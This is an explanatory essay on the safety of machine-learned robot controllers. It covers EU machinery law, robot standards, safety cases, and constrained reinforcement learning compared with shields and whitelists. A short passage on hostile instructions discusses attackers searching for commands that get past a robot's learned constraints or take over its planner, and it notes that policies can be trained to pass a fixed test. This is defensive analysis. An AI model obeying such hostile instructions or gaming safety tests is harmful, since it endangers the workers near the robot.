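The law is unclear about the most common case, a network that engineers train in advance and then freeze. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so the term might cover only systems that learn after deployment or also those that learned beforehand. The ordinary meaning favours the narrower reading, since a frozen network does not evolve. The Regulation's explanatory recitals also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", but they describe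 it as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which is a poor description of a trained network. The recitals justify stricter treatment of self-evolving systems by their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network shares at least the first two.

A cautious manufacturer could assume the rules cover the frozen network and pay for the assessment. It could also rely on the laser scanner to stop the robot and use the network only to slow the robot earlier.

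The same question applies to shields. If ordinary software checks every action, the safety function contains no machine learning. But FEARL switches its shield off wherever sampling has certified the small network, so in those regions the trained network arguably performs the safety function.

### Legal limits on what the robot may do

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate at varying levels of autonomy, the Regulation forbids the control system from causing actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This is close to a legal requirement for a bounded action space. The manufacturer must also prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

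Software that expands a robot's safe driving area based on its own measurements could be hard to approve. The manufacturer would probably have to set an outer boundary in the original risk assessment and let the software expand the area only within it. A whitelist that any supervisor can add to from a tablet would present the same problem.

The Regulation also sets minimum periods for keeping records:

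- **Ten years for the technical file.** It includes the risk assessment and test results. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, the data, and the testing and validation processes.
- **Five years for safety software versions.** The machine must log each version uploaded after it goes on sale, along with data about interventions. The period runs from the upload.
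- **One year for safety decisions.** In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must record data on how they reached their decisions. The period runs from the collection of the data.

The last two kinds of record are required only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a person and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use. The Regulation would make some such systems keep a record, but this provision gives neither the driver nor the safety representative a right to see it. A warehouse that wants to investigate its own near misses should put access to the logs in the purchase contract.

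### Updating an approved robot

Software updates do not automatically require a new approval, but the Regulation requires one after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protection, such as a protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable.

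A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose the warehouse itself retrains the picking policy so that the robot can lift 25 kg crates, and the robot then needs a counterweight to stay upright. The warehouse would have to assess the modified robot and sign a declaration for it. It probably would not have to do either if it retrained the policy only to recognise a new label.

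According to the recitals, the risk assessment should address software updates that the manufacturer foresees when the machine goes on sale. A manufacturer that plans to release a new policy every month should therefore describe those updates in the original assessment, including what they may change.

The manufacturer of a system with a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for each one. If a learned person detector changed every month, the manufacturer might need 60 approvals over the life of a five-year certificate.

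Another legal route, *full quality assurance*, seems better suited to frequent changes. The notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing, testing and inspecting its products, and may visit unannounced. The manufacturer has to report intended changes to that system, such as a new way of testing detectors, but not necessarily each new detector that goes through the approved process. This saves time, but it means an outside expert may never examine the version of the detector running in the warehouse.

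### Moving the rules for AI into machinery law

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its own requirements to AI safety components in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Eurogip explains that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, according to an explanatory document from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

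Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They also object that the Commission has until August 2028 to act, and that nobody yet knows how fully it will carry over the safeguards. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, but a standard cannot create a legal duty that is not in the law.

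Their concern about the gap is reasonable, but they overstate it when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. The regulation has the rules on outside assessment, movement limits and decision records described above, and it requires protection against foreseeable malicious interference. It has much less on the quality of training data, which matters a great deal for a network that must recognise people in unusual clothing or postures. The 2026 act also postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems in general, so manufacturers would not have had to meet all of them immediately anyway.

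### Standards and their status

The Regulation sets goals, such as preventing hazardous situations, and leaves most technical details to standards. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. If they do, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

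Many of the speed and force rules described earlier come from ISO 10218:2025, an international standard already in force. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, adopted it in the United States as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. In *Q&A*, Mattalian (2026) interviewed an A3 leader about what manufacturers should consider before adding new systems. ISO 10218-2 excludes robots on mobile platforms, so the warehouse engineers would also need a standard for mobile robots, which in the United States is ANSI/A3 R15.08.

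Three other ISO standards were still drafts in June 2026. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is the first in a planned series for robots that have to balance. *Robotics — Safety requirements* sets out requirements common to service and industrial robots, but excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers. It might eventually help with machines that fit neither.

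| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft |

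ISO 25785-1 is a committee draft, which normally still has to pass a vote by national standards bodies, so it is well behind ISO 13482. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyers' guide, reported on 21 September that neither standard had been published. A company that wants to sell a walking humanoid in Europe in January 2027 may therefore have no dedicated standard to use in showing that the robot is safe. Researchers have not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to standards.

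### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Most industrial machines become safer when they lose power. The warehouse robot stays upright on its wheels with its motors off, and brakes can hold the arm in place. ISO 25785-1 covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", such as two-legged robots and some that balance on wheels.

Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall loses power while leaning forward 5 degrees, and its joints lock so that it topples like a uniform pole. It hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. That is 35 times the 0.20 m/s that the contact limits allowed for the loaded warehouse arm near a trapped hand. If the joints go limp instead, the robot will crumple and probably land closer to its feet, but it can still fall on somebody.

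A safer stop would keep the motors on until the robot has put both feet down and crouched or sat, and only then cut the power. The Machinery Regulation permits a stop that leaves the motors powered, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. It also requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements.

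But the robot can crouch only if its battery, joint sensors and balance controller still work, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. The Regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. Where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, manufacturers must come as close as possible, so the law does not rule out balancing robots. Manufacturers might add a backup battery or mechanical joints that fold in a controlled way.

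Balance control then becomes a safety function. If the controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning, the manufacturer has to work out whether it counts as self-evolving. Keeping people away from the robot is simpler but takes a lot of space. Someone walking towards the falling humanoid at 1.6 m/s would cover about 1.9 m before it landed, so the robot would need roughly 3.6 m of clear floor in the worst case.

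### China's plan to grade humanoid robots

On 25 August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 (闫, 2026, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*). The draft, open for comment until 23 September, calls for common methods of testing and grading robots' capabilities, requirements for work in industrial settings, and a unique identifier for each robot. It also covers safety governance and ethics. The ministry expects more than 200 companies to apply the standards.

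Grades could help a buyer compare robots' picking skills, which a CE mark does not. The timing matters because Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July, and the government was aiming for the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots. But a high capability grade would not by itself show that a robot is safe, since a robot can sort parcels quickly and still hit people. The plan's value will depend on whether the tests count a task completed unsafely as a failure, and whether a grade lapses when the developer changes the software.

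### A fixed test or a safety case

A regulator could approve learned robots the way countries license drivers, with a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark. Singapore requires self-driving vehicles to pass tests on a closed course before they use public roads. Azuki Kim's RoboGate applies the same idea to robot arms. The advantages are that every developer faces the same test, buyers can compare results, and developers can't offset a collision with a persuasive report.

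Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of the safety standard UL 4600, has argued that a driving test is not enough for a self-driving car. An examiner can assume that a human candidate recognises a child in a Halloween costume, but not that a neural network does. Evidence from robot arms supports him, since one reliable policy failed most of the time after the camera was moved. Developers can also train a policy on a published test until it passes, without making it much better at anything else.

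A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at self-driving vehicles, takes this approach. It lists hazards and questions that the developer must address, but sets no minimum level of performance. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements during use that can reveal errors in the argument.

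For the warehouse robot, one claim might be that no dropped box will hit anybody. Suppose a gate keeps people at least 1.5 m from any raised box, and a limiter stops the robot from moving a box faster than 1 m/s. A box that falls from a height of 1.5 m takes about 0.55 seconds to land, so it travels at most 0.55 m sideways. Half the box's length adds 0.3 m, so the box lands within 0.85 m. The evidence would be tests of the gate and the limiter, plus a check that boxes don't bounce or roll much further.

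Critics object that a company can write a convincing argument for an unsafe machine. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. He recommended keeping safety cases but reforming them.

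When a robot's policy changes every month but its safety functions stay the same, a safety case is more suitable than a fixed test. A new picking policy may drop more boxes, but it can't open the gate or raise the speed limit, so the argument about falling boxes still holds. Engineers need to recheck only the claims that depend on the policy. If they relied entirely on a test of the drop rate, they would have to repeat the whole test for each update.

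The engineers should still run a fixed set of trials on every version and include the results as evidence, because a failure is harder to excuse when the pass mark was set in advance. They should also ask somebody outside the development team to look for gaps in the case. If an update teaches the robot to hand boxes directly to people, the gate can no longer separate the robot from them, and the engineers need a new argument before they release the update.

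## Comparing whitelists, bounded spaces, shields and learned constraints

A gate can't protect a worker who takes boxes straight from the robot's gripper, and engineers have no equations for how every worker will reach out. They could instead train the robot's policy to avoid hurting people. This learned constraint leaves the robot's whole action space available, so the workers' safety depends on how well the training worked.

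### How a policy learns a limit

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the training program assigns a cost to each violation. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r] subject to E[Σ γ^t c] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Many methods turn the limit into a price by solving the *Lagrangian* form of the problem:

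min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of E[Σ γ^t (r − λc)] + λd.

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. The program raises λ while the measured cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d.

Suppose a shortcut between two shelves saves the warehouse robot time worth 0.3 points, but the robot bumps a shelf on 20% of the trips that use it. The penalty is λ points per bump, and the limit is 0.1 bumps per trip. At λ = 1 the expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the policy always takes the shortcut and bumps shelves at twice the permitted rate. The program then raises λ. Once λ passes 1.5, the policy stops taking the shortcut, the bumps stop and λ falls again. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

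The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut on half of its trips. It meets the limit exactly but still bumps a shelf about 30 times in 300 deliveries. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that limits on expected cost can also permit rare catastrophic failures. A limit of zero would exclude such failures in theory, because costs are never negative and can't cancel out. But a training program estimates the average cost from a finite number of runs, which can't distinguish a failure probability of zero from one in a million. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much cost as a collision at the start.

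A *learned safety critic* is a network that estimates the worst moment ahead instead of the total cost. Tayal and Nambi train theirs towards

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] ),

where ℓ(s) is the current safety margin. This resembles the reachability calculation, but the robot's experience takes the place of the equations. It is also weaker, because reachability assumes the worst disturbance and this rule averages over possible next states. If an action leads to a margin of 0.15 m in 99% of cases and −1 m in the other 1%, the average is still about 0.14 m, and the critic can rate the action as safe.

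Engineers can use a critic to filter actions at run time, as a shield without a proof of safety. Tayal and Nambi use theirs only during training. They train the policy only for reward where the critic rates its action as safe, and only for safety elsewhere.

### Training a VLA under constraints

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA that controls a mobile robot with an arm. They trained it in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects close together, objects about to fall, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counted as 1 in the safety constraint. They compared it with a VLA trained by a similar method for reward alone.

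| Task | Success, reward only | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, reward only | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly. A fixed penalty did worse, with 45% success and a cost of 18.2 on the fetching task. Zhang and colleagues also report that the worst runs, which an average can hide, were one thirty-fifth as severe as before.

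Still, a robot that averages eight violations per fetch is far from safe. The researchers set the training limit at 20% of the violations reached with reward-only training, rather than at zero. When Tayal and Nambi retested SafeVLA, they counted a run as successful only if it contained no violation, and the success rate was 59% for finding objects and 34% for fetching them. If their tests are comparable to the original ones, about a third of the searches and nearly half of the fetches originally counted as successful had included a violation. Tayal and Nambi's own method raised the violation-free success rates to 68% for finding and 49% for fetching.

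*SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a robot inside a learned video simulator, so it can learn from collisions without hitting real objects. The researchers tested the method in simulated scenes that Hu and colleagues had built to test their AEGIS filter. When obstacles were near the target, SafeDojo completed tasks without collisions 8.25 percentage points more often than the best of six other methods, which included AEGIS and SafeVLA. When obstacles were in the arm's path, an arrangement it had not trained on, SafeDojo only roughly matched the strongest method that learns without such a simulator.

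### Direct comparisons with verified methods

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) compared a verified shield with constrained learning on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot drives to goals or buttons among obstacles. The shield prevented every collision, but it did not cover wrong button presses, which the button task also counts as violations. Buttons were left out because the shield's proof assumes that stopping is safe, and a button can become wrong at the moment the robot touches it. Constrained learning significantly reduced wrong presses.

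In a second task, a six-joint arm reached for targets near a moving simulated person. The shield's fallback ran in 2.5% of steps. The researchers cut this to about 0.25% by changing risky actions before they triggered the fallback. They also tried constrained learning to limit use of the fallback, but even after extensive tuning they found no policy that both performed well and needed the fallback less. All the policies in this task had the shield, so the result concerns smoothness, not collisions. The Safety Gym comparison somewhat favours the shield, which received the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had only simulated laser distances.

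In a newer comparison, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) measured how often simulated robots stayed safe when asked to follow paths designed to lead out of the safe area. Their method permits an action only if a learned recovery policy could still steer the robot afterwards into a small region that engineers have proved safe. They tested each method in 10,000 runs per task.

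| Method | Safe runs, lane-keeping | Safe runs, quadrotor loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian constrained learning | 30.0% | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Reward with a heavy fixed penalty | 100% | 99.9% |
| Verified recovery | 100% | 100% |

Verified recovery was also accurate, with a typical sideways error in the lane of 0.53 m, compared with 0.52 m for the Lagrangian method and 1.11 m for the heavy penalty. The heavy penalty's safety record suggests that the constrained methods failed partly because they are hard to train, not only because they limit an average. *SB-TRPO* (2025) supports this. On the harder tasks of Safety Gym's successor, none of the constrained methods came close to perfect safety, and one popular Lagrangian method often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both.

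The simulated robots in Yun's tests moved exactly as the model predicted, so the perfect scores say little about a robot with worn brakes.

### How much each approach permits

In the braking example, the robot is moving at 1 m/s and can choose any acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s². One fixed range that is safe at every gap of 0.30 m or more runs from −2 to −0.95 m/s², about 26% of the accelerations. This range allows only braking, so the robot could never speed up, and engineers would have to cap the speed instead. A state-dependent set permits the same 26% at 0.30 m, but about 72% at 0.40 m and all accelerations at 0.47 m or more.

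A whitelist can fall anywhere between these. Suppose it has three entries for this speed: brake fully, hold speed if the gap is at least 0.35 m, and accelerate fully if the gap is at least 0.47 m. At a gap of 0.40 m, the robot may brake or hold speed but not accelerate. The conditions make the list a coarse shield, since it excludes every acceleration between the listed ones.

A learned constraint can permit more than any of these because it doesn't have to allow for the worst case. For example, at a measured gap of 0.40 m, a shield that allows for sensor errors of up to 2 cm and 0.05 m/s permits just under half of the accelerations. If large errors were rare in training, a trained policy can use the full 72% that are safe when the measurements are right. But if the errors are at their worst and the policy accelerates at 0.87 m/s² for a tenth of a second before braking fully, the robot hits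 the pallet at about 0.46 m/s.

Some of the performance lost to a shield is avoidable. Oh and colleagues prove that if a filter blocks only actions that would leave the largest possible safe set, training with it can reach the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. In their tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop allowed no violations, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. A filter that relied on a learned critic allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered training. The loss in coverage therefore comes from the gap between the verified safe action set V(s) and the true one, S(s), which better methods can narrow. When Yun's group replaced a formula-based recovery policy with a learned one, the typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 m.

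### Robustness under five disturbances

**Sensor error** does not affect a limiter that reads only the robot's own speed sensors. A shield must also locate obstacles, and large errors can leave it with no action to permit. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a predictive filter stopped working at a high noise level because its solver failed, while a learned filter had no violations. A stored fallback would have handled the solver's failure.

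A physical margin helps learned filters too. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot with a learned filter completed all ten runs among obstacles, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. The learned safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, but the robot never collided because the software treated obstacles as larger than they were. Ten runs are too few to show a low failure rate.

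A shield that relies on a **wrong dynamics model** calculates the wrong safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared two learned critics under this kind of model error. The critic that judged each state and action together was more robust than the one that needed a model to predict the next state. Engineers can also design a shield to tolerate some model error. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that such a shield prevented a simulated humanoid from hitting itself during movements that would otherwise have made it do so.

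Learned constraints work less well in unfamiliar surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their simulated homes, SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8 per run for picking up objects and from 9.0 to 15.3 for fetching them. (The paper gives the normal fetching cost as 8.1 in one table and 9.0 in another.) A shield with a laser scanner would not depend on colour, although it could miss a glass door.

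Tayal and Nambi's policy was less affected by new colours than SafeVLA. On a wheeled robot, its cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.6. They attribute this to the critic, which they say becomes more cautious when uncertain and steers the policy towards recovery. But the policy runs without the critic after training, so the smaller rise must have another cause.

**Hostile instructions** test whether the protection is separate from the model that reads them. When Zhang and colleagues gave SafeVLA unfamiliar instructions that it could not carry out, its safety cost was 2.2 per run, compared with 71.7 for the reward-only VLA. This is good evidence about confusing instructions, but weaker evidence about an attacker, who would keep searching for an instruction that works.

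Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, argue that a final check on each motion still helps after an attacker has taken over the planner. They tested their learned check with obstacles, not attackers. It cut the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero in 100 runs with a simulated arm, but only from 59% to 29% in one maze and from 65% to 41% in a larger one.

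**Hazards nobody specified** are a problem for every approach. AEGIS avoids only one obstacle, preferably picked from a predefined list. Learned constraints need examples of hazards to learn from. When Zhang's group trained in simple rooms without the five kinds of hazard, the safety cost in object-finding tasks rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

Tayal and Nambi reduce the work of specifying harm by having a person or program mark only whether anything unsafe happened during a run. A vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. If the scores rank a safe image as more dangerous than an unsafe one, a larger model proposes another question. The method can detect hazards that nobody has put into a formula, but a person or program still has to recognise the harm.

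| | Whitelist | Bounded action space | Shield | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 1 m/s and 0.40 m | Two of three listed commands | 26% of accelerations | 72% of accelerations | 100%, including unsafe ones |
| Sensor error | A false reading can satisfy a skill's starting conditions | Limits on the robot's own speed still hold | Holds up to the assumed error | A little noise raised one tested policy's failure rate from 2.9% to 39% |
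| Wrong dynamics | Earlier tests no longer apply | The cap limits impact speed but not stopping distance | The proof fails beyond the allowed mismatch | Copes best with changes like those in training |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Blocks unlisted skills, but listed ones may fail | The same limits apply everywhere | Holds if the sensors detect the obstacles | New colours raised SafeVLA's picking cost almost fivefold |
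| Hostile instructions | ROSClaw blocked every forbidden command, but permitted ones can do harm | The model cannot raise the cap | Blocks unsafe motions, but not a delivery to the wrong table | One network both reads the instruction and applies the constraint |
| Unspecified hazards | Blocks new skills, but not new dangers in a listed skill | Does not stop a slow arm from spilling boiling water | Thumm's shield could not cover wrong buttons | Needs examples and somebody to label the harm |

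### The case for learned constraints

Training does not require equations for objects that are difficult to model, such as a half-full sack, and it can discourage harms that are hard to state formally, such as reaching across fragile objects. It can also help when no safe action remains and a shield could offer only its fallback. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter for a humanoid robot that, in that case, looks for the action with the least predicted harm. In a demonstration, a hard push knocked the real robot over, and it fell away from the boxes it was meant to protect. According to *SafeDojo*, barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, and the collisions that remained with AEGIS support this.

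Learning does not fully remove the need for a model, however. SafeVLA trained for 15 to 25 million steps in a simulator, which is itself a model of the robot and its surroundings. On a real robot making ten decisions a second, 25 million steps would take 29 days, and the robot would commit violations during that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a robot's unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike a language model's mistakes in training. Verified methods can sometimes work without explicit equations. Oh's group used only a simulator and the fact that a stationary car is safe.

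The harms that are hardest to define are often less serious. Engineers can state precisely that the arm must not hit a person at speed, and they need strong assurance that it won't. Careless stacking is harder to define, but the usual result is a dented box, so limiting it on average is acceptable. Some harms are both serious and hard to define, such as scalding somebody while pouring boiling water. Engineers should leave such a skill off the whitelist until they have better evidence that it is safe.

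### Combining the approaches

The warehouse engineers can use all four approaches together:

1. A whitelist permits four skills, and a signed mission fixes the box and the destination.
2. Training adds costs for dented boxes and for proposals that the shield has to change.
3. A shield restricts acceleration near pallets and people.
4. A separate safety controller caps speed and force.

Each layer can reduce coverage. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.40 m, and the safety controller caps its speed at 1 m/s. The shield permits accelerations from −2 to 0.87 m/s², but the cap rules out everything above zero, so only 50% remain. The fallback also has to pass every layer, as full braking does here.

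Safety layers protect against one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the policy and the shield each miss a person in 1% of encounters. If the misses are independent, both layers miss the person in 1 in 10,000 encounters. But if both use the same camera, and a dirty lens causes half of each layer's misses, both miss the person in about 1 in 200 encounters, which is 50 times as often.

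Software can create the same problem. Tayal and Nambi initialize their critic's vision network from the VLA's when they can, so both may fail to detect the same objects. A critic like this would be a poor independent check at run time. Thumm's shield didn't have this weakness in Safety Gym because it received exact positions, but a warehouse robot has to measure them. The layers can also share an assumption. If the shield and the protective distance rely on the same braking figure, both fail when a wet floor makes the robot take longer to stop.

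A policy trained behind a shield may not provide a separate layer of protection. When Yun and colleagues removed the verified layer from their trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to zero. This is an extreme case because their path deliberately led into the forbidden area. Still, engineers should test the policy in simulation with the shield off before relying on it to avoid unsafe actions.

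They can test the other layers by causing one fault at a time, for example by covering the camera, wetting the floor or giving the planner a false instruction, and recording which layers still respond. If covering the camera disables both the policy's caution and the shield, only the speed and force limits remain. The loaded arm would then have to stay at or below 0.20 m/s wherever it could trap somebody's hand.
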